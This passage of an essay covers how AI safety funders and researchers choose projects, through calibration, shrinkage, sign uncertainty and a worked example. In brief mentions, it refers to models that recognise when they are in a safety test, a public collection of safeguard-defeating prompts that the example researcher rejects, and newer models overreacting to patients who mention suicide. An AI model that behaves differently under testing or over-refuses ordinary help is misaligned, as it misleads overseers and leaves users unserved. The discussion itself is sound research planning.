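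Sempere was very surprised by how often one person's two ranges for the same grant failed to overlap. If 90% ranges are well calibrated, two of them will both contain the true value at least 80% of the time, and ranges that contain the same value must overlap. At most 20% of pairs should therefore fail to overlap. For five of the grants, 9 of the 25 pairs did not overlap, and eight of those came from two of the five people. Either these two were far too confident or they had answered different questions each time.

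Many participants attributed most of the total value to a single grant. One participant attributed 71% of it to Oxford research on the politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as to the next most valuable grant. The participants broadly agreed that several grants were close to worthless, but not on whether any had done harm.

After the discussion, everyone's ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped, but some were very wide. One ran from −16 to 54, and another ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other estimate. Sempere considers the agreement a weak sign of accuracy, since the participants may have learned from one another or just followed the group. He suggests asking a separate group to make its own estimates and comparing the two sets.

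One participant estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 300 microdooms. Anyone who accepts both that and Neyman's estimate of 200 microdooms for a Bores win must think that Bores's career in Congress and beyond would reduce risk as much as eight months of Christiano's work. That may be true, but the comparison would be easier to overlook without a common unit.

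The experiment took 20 to 40 hours in all, or a few hours per grant. Sempere calculates that, at that rate, about one full-time person could cover the 300 to 1,000 grants he guessed effective altruists make each year.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

When a funder picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. If five projects are all worth 10 points, and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 5, the highest estimate will be 15.8 on average. The funder who picks that project expects 15.8 points and gets 10. With 100 such projects, the highest estimate averages 22.5, so it becomes less believable as the list gets longer.

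In the six-option example, the five listed projects are worth between 6 and 15 points and average 10. If those figures were estimates with a typical error of about 3.5 points, they could easily differ this much even if all five projects were equally good.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves:

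**Corrected estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)**

**Weight = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)**

Shrinkage corrects estimates by pulling them towards the prior mean, and it pulls the least reliable ones hardest. The weight on an estimate is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance, where each variance is the square of a standard deviation. Suppose similar projects have a mean value of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. One project has an estimate of 40 with a typical error of 15, so its weight is 25 / (25 + 225) = 0.1 and its corrected value is 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 13. Another has an estimate of 18 with a typical error of 5, so its weight is 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5 and its corrected value is 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. A funder should choose the second project, even though the first had an estimate more than twice as high.

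In the six-option example, the same prior would put security ahead of advocacy, by 11.5 to 11, if the typical error were 3 points for security and 10 for advocacy. If all the errors are equal, shrinkage lowers the funder's expectations but does not change the ranking.

### Where the prior comes from

A funder with a long record can estimate how much the true values of projects vary by judging past grants some years later. A funder without one can use a large set of its current estimates, since their variance is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If 50 estimates have a standard deviation of 13 and their errors have a standard deviation of 12, the true values have a standard deviation of √(169 − 144) = 5. Having several people value the same projects independently helps to measure the error, though it will miss any mistake they all share.

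A wrong prior can reverse the order again:

| Prior | Estimate of 40, error 15 | Estimate of 18, error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 10, standard deviation 5 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Mean 15, standard deviation 5 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 10 | 19.2 | 16.4 |

The first project ranks higher if the prior mean exceeds 12.5 or the prior standard deviation exceeds about 6.9. Both thresholds are close to the values used here. In the calculation from 50 estimates, a typical error of 11 instead of 12 would raise the standard deviation from 5 to 6.9, and the two projects would rank equally. When such a small change in the prior could change the ranking, the funder should treat the choice as open and try to reduce the error of 15.

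A bell curve is also a poor prior if a few projects are worth far more than the rest, as is probably true in AI safety, because it implies that any project that looks exceptional has been misjudged. The funder can instead apply the same formula to the logarithms of the values. For example, Neyman later wrote that donations to Bores in December 2025 were about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities. Suppose a typical political donation is about as good as a donation to those charities, the true value of a political donation usually differs from that by a factor of 3, and estimates like Neyman's are usually off by a factor of 10. The weight on the estimate is then 0.19, and the corrected figure is 25^0.19, or about 1.8 times. If the true values usually differ by a factor of 10, the weight is 0.5 and the corrected figure is 5 times.

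On either prior, the donation still looks better than the standard charities, but by much less than a factor of 25. The optimizer's curse applies here because Neyman compared many opportunities before calling this one the best. But he may have already discounted the figure, in which case correcting it again would go too far. A funder should ask whether an estimate comes straight from a model or has already been adjusted for the author's doubts.

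### The dispute over explicit numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take rough estimates of impact literally. He thought people should adjust them using a prior, but that they can rarely do this well with a formula and that most who try adjust too little. In his experience, the more GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

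In 2014 Holden Karnofsky distinguished two ways of deciding. Someone using sequence thinking makes a best guess at each step in a single chain of reasoning and accepts the conclusion. Someone using cluster thinking considers several perspectives, such as an estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of each according to how much they trust it.

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking can lead to different decisions even when both people have the same doubts. Suppose a project is 25 times as good as the alternative if a model is right, and worthless if it is wrong, and the model has only a 10% chance of being right. A sequence thinker calculates 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 and funds the project. A cluster thinker may well decline if the other perspectives all count against it, and raising the model's figure to 250 would not change their mind. Karnofsky preferred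 cluster thinking for making decisions, but thought sequence thinking was better for discussing ideas and discovering unusual ones.

People who prefer explicit estimates reply that a cluster thinker's weights are guesses too, and nobody else can check them. The perspectives may also share a source, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Cluster thinking also favours conventional choices, so it might have counted against AI safety twenty years ago, when the field looked odd from most perspectives.

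Shrinkage addresses part of Karnofsky's concern, but if every estimate gets the same weight, an extreme one still has a very large effect. A funder who uses shrinkage should therefore assume that more extreme estimates have larger errors.

An estimate that Sempere made as a contrast to the experiment gives both sides some support. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that the company DeepMind would then be the one to build it. He guessed that the Oxford group would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 gives 0.16%, but Sempere got 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50%. Using ranges instead of single figures, he got 0.52%, but those ranges multiply out to about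 0.05%, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

Readers can find these slips only because Sempere wrote out every step. They could not check a general impression that the Oxford group was excellent in the same way. But a funder who saw only "0.52%" would have had no reason to doubt it, because precise figures can make the guesses behind them look more careful than they are.

Rough estimates can also distract from what they leave out. One reader of Neyman's first post worried that Bores, who had presented safety rules as good for innovation, might oppose a ban on building the most advanced AI. For someone who thinks such a ban is the best hope, the estimate might have the wrong sign, and none of its inputs allows for this.

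Applicants will also learn what a funder rewards. Someone who exaggerates each of six inputs by 30% can make a project look nearly five times better without any single figure seeming unreasonable. A funder who asks for estimates should supply the common inputs, such as the value of a change in government policy, and ask applicants only for the inputs they know best.

### When an estimate beats a simple rule

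Rough estimates are most useful when projects differ enormously in impact. The next table shows the chance that two estimates rank a pair of projects correctly, assuming their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| True difference in value | Estimates typically off by a factor of 3 | Estimates typically off by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 58% |
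| 10 times | 93% | 76% |
| 100 times | over 99% | 92% |

If a simple rule, such as following a good expert, picks the better of two projects 70% of the time, it beats either kind of estimate when one project is twice as good as the other. When one is a hundred times as good, even the poor estimates are right much more than 70% of the time, and a wrong choice loses the most impact in those cases.

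Estimates also work better for comparing similar projects, because errors in the steps they share cancel out. Neyman's second choice was the campaign of Scott Wiener, another state legislator running for Congress. A donor choosing between Bores and Wiener doesn't need to know how much the government's decisions affect existential risk, since that effect is the same for both. Comparing Bores with a grant for interpretability requires an estimate of that effect, and the donor will have to rely much more on the prior.

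Sempere recommends quick relative estimates for minor decisions and a worked-out path to impact for major ones. This seems right, mainly because a funder can question a worked-out path when it conflicts with a simpler rule. For example, Neyman's reasoning implies that donating to Bores was 25 times better than donating to the standard charities. If the rest of that reasoning holds, the 2% estimate would have to fall to 0.08% to make the two equal. A donor can ask people who know Congress whether one determined member makes that little difference.

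## Choosing when the work might do harm

A rough estimate can be wrong about both how much a project helps and whether it helps at all. In the six-option example, the table shows the funder that advocacy does harm if AI comes later. Real funders face sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a project helps or harms on balance), and they usually have no table that shows the harm.

### How safety work can backfire

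Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, could do harm even though it looks like one of the safest things to fund. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, lists several ways this could happen in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A promising method might draw people away from another that would have worked. A method that only partly works might convince people that the problem is solved. Developers who feel sure they can control their models may be more willing to press ahead, and a small group of people could use obedient AI to seize power.

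Safety research can also speed up AI development by increasing sales. A technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them more useful to customers, and the income can pay for the next, more powerful model.

Advocates can do harm just by annoying someone important, and Karnofsky has heard many stories of good safety researchers doing this. He thinks the risk of doing harm is greater in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die. Almost any AI proposal has a coalition working for the opposite. For example, rules that confine advanced AI to a few supervised projects may make misaligned AI less likely, but they also make it easier for a few people to take control. Spreading AI widely has the reverse effects. Karnofsky argues that most AI policy pushes the world one way or the other, so its chance of doing harm approaches 50%.

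### A graph that investors use

People act on measurements, so measuring AI might do harm even though it seems more neutral than trying to change it. METR's best-known graph shows how quickly the 50% time horizon of AI models is growing. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (June 2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, argues that the graph probably increases the risk of catastrophe.

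According to the essay, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on, and used the trend in METR's graph to forecast that by 2028 agents would reliably do work that takes an expert a day. The essay infers that the graph brought more money into AI. It also compares the trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat that pace as a target because any company that was slower would fall behind.

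This is weak evidence that the graph changed anyone's investments, since people who cite it might have invested anyway. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) also suspects that the graph influenced significant investment. But both essays rely partly on the same remark by an OpenAI employee, so they aren't independent.

One reader replied that the graph appeared only in March 2025, after many of the models on it had been released. It therefore can't have caused the growth it first recorded, though it could have sped up later growth. A METR employee, speaking personally, responded to a similar worry by conceding that it is hard to draw attention to such a measure during a boom without creating some hype, but still considers the project's overall impact highly positive. Governments can also use the graph, as the June essay accepts.

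Some of the harm may come from people reading too much into the graph. It shows time horizons at 50% success, so an investor who expects reliable work on the basis of it is going well beyond the data. In a January 2026 note on the graph's limitations, METR explains that measuring time horizons at 99% reliability would need a much larger and better set of tasks.

The six-option table leaves out this kind of harm because it keeps the probability of each scenario fixed. Suppose the world would be 100 points worse off if AI came soon than if it came later. Evaluations are worth 8 points in the table. If publishing their results attracted enough investment to raise the chance of "soon" by about 8 percentage points, the harm would cancel the whole benefit. A rise of one percentage point would cancel only about an eighth of it. The funder therefore needs to estimate how much publishing the results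 would speed up AI development, and evidence that investors have read them isn't enough to do that.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* recommends shifting effort towards tests that show what developers should improve, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. This seems sensible when two tests are about equally informative, but a government deciding how urgently to act still needs to know what AI can do.

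### Failure that looks like success

Brinkman and a co-author (2026), in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, describe "hidden failure", in which a project achieves nothing or does harm without the people running it noticing. They use a simple equation:

**Impact = adoption × effectiveness**

Work is adopted when people use, cite or fund it, and effective when this reduces the risk. A team can easily see when nobody uses its software, and can change it until somebody does. It is much harder to tell when the software has users but makes no difference to the risk. A company has an advantage here, because paying customers are most of what it needs.

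A project can be ineffective because it addresses the wrong problem or offers the wrong solution. Brinkman and his co-author give the example of interpretability research that is technically new but doesn't help anyone make AI safer. Other researchers might still cite such work for years.

If effectiveness is negative, wider adoption increases the harm. Suppose each developer who adopts a flawed safety test becomes overconfident and adds 2 points of risk. Ten such developers add 20 points. The team behind the test could still mistake its growing user numbers for success and ask for a larger grant.

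A developer who read the essay said their health application still runs on older AI models because newer ones overreact when a patient mentions suicide. If other developers have the same experience, a change that raises a safety score may be pushing vulnerable people towards older models. This is only one developer's account, but a benchmark of refusals would not measure this effect.

The essay's examples are types of work rather than documented failures, so it doesn't show how common hidden failure is. It does suggest asking an applicant with impressive user numbers what they would expect to see if the work were useless, and whether that would differ from what they see now. Brinkman and his co-author say that experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help, so a funder should consult experts before adoption grows.

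### What Karnofsky and Clifton said

The essay opens by claiming that Karnofsky thinks there is a 49% chance his actions are making things worse. A footnote explains that this is a paraphrase, and it is only roughly right. The numbers came from the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who asked whether a well-defined project could be 60% likely to do good and 40% likely to be "neutral or harmful", or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. In his wording, the 49% includes projects that make no difference.

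Karnofsky answered that, for attempts to improve the future over billions of years, he tends to think the odds are "worse than 51/49" and get closer to even as people learn of more considerations. He agreed that 60/40 was more reasonable for goals with a smaller scope. The paraphrase captures his doubt, but it leaves out the time span and changes "neutral or harmful" to "worse".

He still considers AI safety work high-impact. Suppose a project will either remove or add 1,000 microdooms. With a 60% chance of removing them, it removes 200 on average. With a 51% chance, it removes 20. The extra uncertainty about whether the project helps or harms reduces its expected value by nine-tenths but doesn't make it worthless. This fits Karnofsky's view that AI is probably the most important cause, though not by many orders of magnitude.

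The chance of harm also means little without the size of the harm. If AI had a 51% chance of coming later and a 49% chance of coming soon, advocacy would be more likely to do harm than good. Its expected value would still be 0.49 × 35 − 0.51 × 15 = 9.5 points, because the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss.

Brinkman and his co-author also write that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk for "similar reasons". The centre works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Clifton wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of this work, meaning whether it does more good than harm. He left the post because of this doubt, but he gave no probability of doing harm. Karnofsky has a reason to continue because he thinks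 the odds are very slightly favourable, whereas Clifton thought he could not say whether good or harm was more likely.

The centre's other conceptual researchers had reached a conclusion similar to Clifton's, but the board and the rest of the staff had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue. Clifton moved part of his time to grantmaking for animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that the same doubts didn't apply there. His departure shows how seriously he took the problem, but it isn't evidence that the centre's work does harm.

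### Vetoes and reversible steps

Some funders refuse any project that could do serious harm. In the six-option example, a funder who has not thought of option E and rejects anything that could score below −10 chooses security instead of advocacy. This lowers the expected value by 3 points, from 15 to 12, which may be reasonable to accept in order to avoid serious harm.

But the veto applies however unlikely the harm is. If the chance that AI comes later were only 5%, advocacy would be worth 32.5 points on average, and vetoing it would lose 20.5 of them. A veto also favours projects whose harms nobody has looked for. Advocacy has a −15 in the table because someone imagined a false alarm, and a careful critic could probably find a scenario in which security backfires too.

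One funder's refusal may not stop a project. Suppose ten funders independently judge a harmful proposal, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is about 65%. The only funder willing to support a project should therefore find out why the others declined.

A gentler rule is to prefer steps the funder can reverse, such as a small first grant. Suppose the funder spends a fifth of the budget on advocacy, then learns for certain which scenario is coming. If AI is coming soon, the rest also goes to advocacy, and the total is 35 points. If it is coming later, the rest goes to training researchers, and the total is 0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × 21 = 13.8 points. The expected value is 26.5 points, compared with 15 for committing the whole budget to advocacy at once.

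Nearly all of this gain comes from what the funder learns. Suppose they learn nothing, and the delay makes the remaining money a third less effective if AI comes soon. The best plan is then to put that money into security, and the whole grant is worth about 10.7 points. So before making a small first grant, a funder should decide what result would change their mind and when they expect to see it.

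The rule also leaves out effects that outlast the funding. Ending a campaign doesn't restore the public's patience, and nobody can withdraw a published method from the people who have read it. On policy, Wiblin suggested developing policies that keep several directions open, but Karnofsky replied that giving a government an option is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power or how they will use it.

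### Work that helps in many scenarios

Another way to avoid harm is to choose work that helps whatever happens. A strict version of this rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Of the five listed options, this is security, which is worth 12 points in both scenarios. Option E would have a better worst case of 15 points.

The result depends heavily on how the funder divides the future into scenarios. Karnofsky points out that if ten companies have similar models, excellent protection against theft at up to three of them brings almost no safety benefit, because a government that wants a model can steal it from another company. (Protection against sabotage differs because each company with a sound model helps.) Suppose the security project is worth 24 points if the other companies protect their models and nothing if they don't, and each is equally likely. Its expected value is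 still 12, but its worst case is now 0. The rule then picks evaluations, which have a worst case of 5, even though their expected value is only 8.

The funder has only described the possible outcomes in more detail, which doesn't change the project's average value. Almost any project has a bad case if its outcomes are described in enough detail, so it is safer to use the rule to find weaknesses and then estimate how likely they are.

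### Spreading the money

A funder can also reduce the possible harm by splitting the budget. If half goes to advocacy and half to training, and results grow in proportion to money, the funder gets 18 points if AI comes soon and 3 if it comes later. The expected value is 12, so avoiding the −15 costs 3 points. Other splits cost less:

| Budget | If soon | If later | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
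| All advocacy | 35 | −15 | 15 |
| Half advocacy, half training | 18 | 3 | 12 |
| Half advocacy, half security | 23.5 | −1.5 | 13.5 |
| 44% advocacy, 56% security | 22.1 | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| All security | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The allocation in the fourth row removes the risk of net harm, at a loss of 1.7 points. Security alone has the same average as the split between advocacy and training, and its result doesn't depend on the scenario. A funder who wants to spread money should therefore compare several mixtures instead of dividing it equally between the favourites.

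Spreading funding across projects does not account for how they interact. A campaign to concentrate AI in a few hands and a campaign to distribute it may cancel each other out, so the funder pays for both and achieves nothing. A funder who cares only about expected value also has no reason to accept less of it in exchange for a less variable result. The case for spreading is stronger when returns diminish, or when the funder suspects that one of the estimates is badly wrong.

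Spreading effort across many projects can make a whole field more likely to do good. Wiblin suggested that doubling every kind of safety work must be more than 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed, because noise averages out over a larger sample. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one point of good and a 49% chance of doing one point of harm. If the results are independent, the chance of doing more good than harm overall is 58% for 101 projects, 74% for 1,001, and 98% for about 10,000.

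The results are unlikely to be independent, because many projects share assumptions, for example that making AI easier to control is good. If the correlation between any two results is just 0.01, and the shared part of the error follows a bell curve, no number of projects can raise the chance much above 58%. Funding a hundred projects that rely on the same assumption gives little protection if that assumption is wrong.

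### Letting personal fit decide

Karnofsky recommends that people choosing a career find several options that seem competitive on impact, with no obvious winner, and then choose by personal fit and energy. In the example, someone who would be one and a half times as productive in security as in advocacy can expect 18 points from security and 15 from advocacy, so fit moves security ahead of advocacy. Training would overtake advocacy only if they were at least 1.7 times as productive in training as in advocacy.

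Personal fit is a good way to choose between close options, since people usually know more about what they do well than about the far future. But better fit can increase the harm someone does as well as the good. If the chance that AI comes soon were 0.2, advocacy would have an expected value of −5, and an advocate who was twice as effective would make that −10. People should therefore check that an option is good enough before asking how well it suits them.

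In some jobs, personal fit may also affect whether the work helps or harms. A patient, tactful person might win over a hostile official whom a more abrasive colleague would turn into an opponent. Karnofsky also argues that fit matters because doing something well can bring unplanned benefits. People once told him that co-founding GiveWell made no sense for anyone who understood AI, but he believes its success helped AI safety. This is one person's experience, and people whose unrelated projects never helped AI safety have less reason to talk about them. Karnofsky also thinks people who would be miserable in AI and happy in another cause should give that a lot of weight, partly because it is probably better for the community to spread out a little.

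### Is there still a reason to prefer anything?

All these rules assume that people can judge, at least roughly, which outcomes are better and how likely they are. DiGiovanni, one of the researchers at Clifton's centre who came to share his view, denies that people can do this for the total consequences of an action. He thinks that no option passes his test because of unawareness. To pass, an option must do better than another under every reasonable choice of numbers.

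Magnus Vinding replies that justification comes in degrees. He objects that DiGiovanni's test lets one dissenting forecast outweigh all the others, and that a tiny change can flip its result. Suppose a funder compares advocacy with doing nothing, and thinks the probability of "soon" is between 0.29 and 0.8. The expected value of advocacy ranges from −0.5 to 25, so the test gives no ranking. If the lower limit rises to 0.31, the expected value ranges from 0.5 to 25, and advocacy ranks above doing nothing. Under Vinding's midpoint formula, the same change only raises the preference for advocacy from 0.96 to its maximum of 1.

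Vinding suggests that people back the best-justified strategies in proportion to the strength of each justification. His leading candidates are research to improve how strategies are compared, and building up money and skilled people that others can redirect later. Both should stay useful if someone discovers that a favoured project does harm.

Clifton was one of the judges of the cluelessness competition, and it was he who worried that the ranges are too vague for Vinding's formula. *Results* also reports his objection that the formula fails a condition called independence, which requires that adding the same background consequences to two options should not change which is better. In this example, a funder considers three forecasts reasonable, and a new law will pass whichever project they choose:

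| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Project Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of the law | −3 | 0 | 3 | |
| Project X plus the law | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Project Y plus the law | −1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Including the law moves Project Y above Project X, although the law has nothing to do with the choice. The funder can avoid this by subtracting Y's value from X's under each forecast before taking the midpoint. The differences are 4, −2 and −2 with or without the law, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest is 1, which favours X. Clifton would look towards a rule of this kind, but a funder who follows it can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

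Vinding replies that a flaw like this may be easier to accept than what DiGiovanni's test implies, and that other graded rules may avoid it. DiGiovanni also rejects the more modest claim that some rules of thumb are "slightly better than others in expectation", because he doesn't think such comparisons make sense for total consequences. He argues too that building up money and people has large side effects, which are just as hard to judge.

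Vinding seems right that a test that ignores the difference between −0.5 and 25 loses useful information. A score of 0.96 on his formula is a reason to go ahead, but the formula can't settle close cases. A score of 0.1, for example, could easily turn negative if the funder set the range again on another day.

The dispute also affects what to fund. *Cluelessness* suggests that people who set aside the consequences they can't judge should arguably prioritise near-term causes. Those who trust their best guesses should look for work that still seems good after they have considered as many remote effects as possible. More cautious people might save their money until the situation is clearer, but waiting can reduce what the money achieves. Suppose the funder in the six-option example plans to pay for training only once it is obvious that AI isn't coming soon. That plan achieves 21 points if AI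 comes later and nothing if it comes soon, so its expected value is 8.4 points, less than the funder would get from paying for security today.

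## Working through one decision

People rarely use just one shortcut. They find a list of projects, cross off the ones that look risky, ask somebody who knows the field, and make a rough estimate if there is time. Suppose a researcher with some experience in machine learning has a grant that pays for a year of work on any AI safety project she likes. (She and her projects are imaginary.)

### The order of the steps

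80,000 Hours' *How to make tough career decisions* describes nine steps, from being clear about the decision and its deadline to acting on it. The researcher follows a similar order. Each step discards information, so she also writes down what she would need to reverse it:

| Step | What she does | What she writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deadline | Allows four weeks for the choice | The project she would pick today |
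| 2. Options | Lists eight projects | Where each idea came from |
| 3. Harm | Strikes out two | The harm she fears, how likely it is, and what change would prevent it |
| 4. Experts | Drops three more | Each expert's reasons and evidence, with separate values for each scenario |
| 5. Estimates | Puts numbers on the last three | Every input as well as the total |
| 6. Choice | Starts one project | The runner-up, and why it lost |
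| 7. Review | Sets a date and a finding that would change her mind | Both, before the work begins |

The quickest steps come first. She can strike out a project in a minute, but discussing one with an expert takes an hour and estimating its impact may take a day. Quick judgements are also the least reliable, and a project she drops early never gets to the more careful steps, so she is most likely to need her notes from the early steps.

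### From eight projects to three

Taking four weeks to choose leaves her 48 weeks of the year instead of 52, so her final choice has to be at least 8.3% better than the project she would have started on the first day. Projects probably differ by much more than that, so the time is worth spending. 80,000 Hours suggests stopping sooner if the best guess is no longer changing, which she can check against her note from the first day.

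According to 80,000 Hours' *Making your plan and putting it into action*, considering too few options is the most dangerous bias in decision-making. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, three trainee researchers, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, describe how they looked for more options. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, then the problems that make alignment hard, then the problems that make each of those hard. Each drew a tree like this alone before they merged the three. They had avoided reading other people's proposals so as not to copy them, but later thought it would be best to draw one tree before reading and another afterwards.

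The trainees had also tried to find the most important problem first, then struggled to think of anything to do about it. They now recommend collecting several very important problems and waiting for a clever idea about any of them. This seems sensible for newcomers, who can't yet tell which problem matters most.

The researcher strikes out two of her eight projects. One is a public collection of prompts that defeat the safeguards of current models. The other is a method for making AI agents more reliable on long tasks, which companies would probably use to build more capable products. 80,000 Hours advises people to look for a way to modify a harmful option before eliminating it. The researcher could send the prompts privately to developers, but she doesn't know anyone who would handle them. If one of her experts turns out to work with such a person, she can put the project back on the list.

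She then asks four experts about the remaining six projects, one expert at a time. She is wary of general praise because of what happened to the three trainees. Their mentor, John Wentworth, told them that their first idea was "the best he's heard yet", and they were excited until they decided it was a silly thing to work on. They had taken his ranking as a measure of quality, but they explain in a footnote that he had seen few other projects from their group and that those were even worse.

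A question from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, was more useful. He asked for a concrete example of how their second idea would help solve alignment. They had no good example, so they dropped the idea.

The researcher therefore asks each expert for an example of how a project would reduce risk, and asks how they arrived at their view. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends the second question to anyone asking for a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. She drops two projects because other teams are about to publish the same work, and a third because nobody can name a person who would use the result. She records these reasons because they could stop applying within the year.

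### Sherburn's checklist

To estimate the value of the last three projects, the researcher needs to know how much each would achieve if it worked, and how likely it is to work. Orpheus16 and danesherbs (2023), in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, give a list that covers both. Dane Sherburn developed it while training as an alignment researcher. The last column sorts his heuristics by what they help to estimate:

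| Heuristic | Question to ask | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Impact | Is there a believable story in which this reduces the risk from AI? | Impact |
| 2. Clarity | Can I explain the research question in a few sentences? | Finishing |
| 3. Relevance | Could the results change my mind about the question? | Finishing with a useful answer |
| 4. Mentorship | Could my mentor, or one I can find, guide me? | Finishing |
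| 5. Feedback | Will I know within a day or a week whether it is working? | Finishing |
| 6. Efficiency | Can I run experiments quickly, for example on existing models? | Finishing |
| 7. Resources | Will I get the data, computing and money, and how soon? | Finishing |
| 8. Excitement | Do I feel energised by it? | Finishing |
| 9. Timespan | Does it fit the time I am willing to give it? | Finishing |
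| 10. Downsides | Could it advance AI capabilities or increase the risk? | Impact |
| 11. Leaveability | How easily could I stop if it fails or I find something better? | The cost of a wrong choice |

Only two of the eleven heuristics concern impact. A project that would achieve nothing could pass the other nine, while an important project with no mentor, slow feedback, slow experiments and uncertain funding would pass only seven. So she should use the first and tenth heuristics to estimate a project's value and the second to ninth to estimate its chance of working, then multiply the two estimates instead of counting how many heuristics it passes.

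In the first heuristic, Sherburn mentions estimating how many microdooms a project would avert. A commenter doubted that a solo project ever reaches one microdoom and suggested counting in nanodooms, each a thousandth of a microdoom. That doubt fits the rough estimate that one person averts less than one microdoom in a year of work. The researcher uses arbitrary points instead, because she only has to compare her own projects.

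### The last three projects

Her remaining projects are a way to detect when a model recognises that it is in a safety test, a tool for monitoring AI agents, and a set of practice problems for new researchers. She puts the chance that AI comes soon at 0.6:

| Project | Chance it works | Value if soon | Value if later | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting test recognition | 40% | 30 | 20 | 10.4 |
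| Monitoring agents | 60% | 20 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Practice problems | 80% | 5 | 20 | 8.8 |

For the first project, 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, and 40% of that is 10.4. The three totals differ by much less than the error in her estimates, and shrinkage would probably bring them closer still. If she had to commit for the whole year, she could reasonably choose any of the three projects.

But the first project could fail early, and she can stop if it does. It has two steps, and both must succeed. One is to build a large set of realistic tests and train a detector on them, which takes 44 weeks and has an 80% chance of success. The other is to check, on a small sample, whether the model's internal activity differs at all between tests and real use, which takes four weeks and has a 50% chance of success.

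Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, argues that researchers should start with whatever gives them the most information per unit of time. If a step's failure becomes clear only at its end, the rule for two steps is:

**Do first the step with the higher value of (chance of failure / time needed)**

The small check scores 0.5/4 = 0.125 a week and the large step scores 0.2/44 = 0.005, so the check should come first. In that order, she spends an average of 26 weeks on the project (4 + 0.5 × 44), because half the time she never has to start the large step. In the reverse order, she spends an average of 47.2 weeks (44 + 0.8 × 4).

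If the check fails, she has 44 of her 48 weeks left for the monitoring tool. Assuming that the tool's value is proportional to the time she gives it, starting with the check is worth 10.4 + 0.5 × 9.6 × 44/48 = 14.8 points. If she did the large step first, the project would be worth only 10.6, since a failure would leave her almost no time for anything else. The first project is therefore clearly the best to start with, although the three totals in the table are nearly equal. Sherburn's eleventh heuristic covers the benefit of checking early, which a table of expected values leaves out.

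Miranda (2026), who teaches research skills at Stanford, gives a simpler rule, which is to reduce a project's biggest uncertainty first. In this case it leads to the same decision. But if the check had an 85% chance of success, the large step would be more uncertain, and Miranda's rule taken literally would put it first. The project would then take 47.2 weeks on average, compared with 41.4 if the check came first, so a quick step can be worth doing first even if it will probably succeed.

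Steinhardt also has a formula for steps that can fail at any point, −ln(chance of success) / time. The two formulas can give different orders in close cases. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The first formula puts the easy task first, while the second narrowly puts the hard one first. By the first method, the two orders differ by six minutes on average, so the choice isn't worth worrying about.

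Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before he started working this way, and afterwards finished a project every four months, though he had changed other habits too. His rule is about finishing projects, so a researcher could follow it perfectly on a project that nobody needs.

### Deciding in advance what would change the choice

Before starting, the researcher writes down that she will review the project after four weeks. If a simple program that reads the model's internal activity correctly labels fewer than 70% of 200 conversations, 100 of them tests and 100 real, she will switch to monitoring agents. She sets the threshold beforehand because after four weeks of work she may be tempted to see promise in a result of 55%. 80,000 Hours gives the similar example of an academic who agrees to reconsider their career if they have no paper in a top journal by the end of their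 doctorate.

She also records how her plans depend on when AI will arrive. If new evidence lowered her estimate of the chance that it arrives "soon" from 0.6 to below about 0.56, the practice problems would become a better fallback than the monitoring tool. She can work this out in a minute because she kept the inputs to her estimates.

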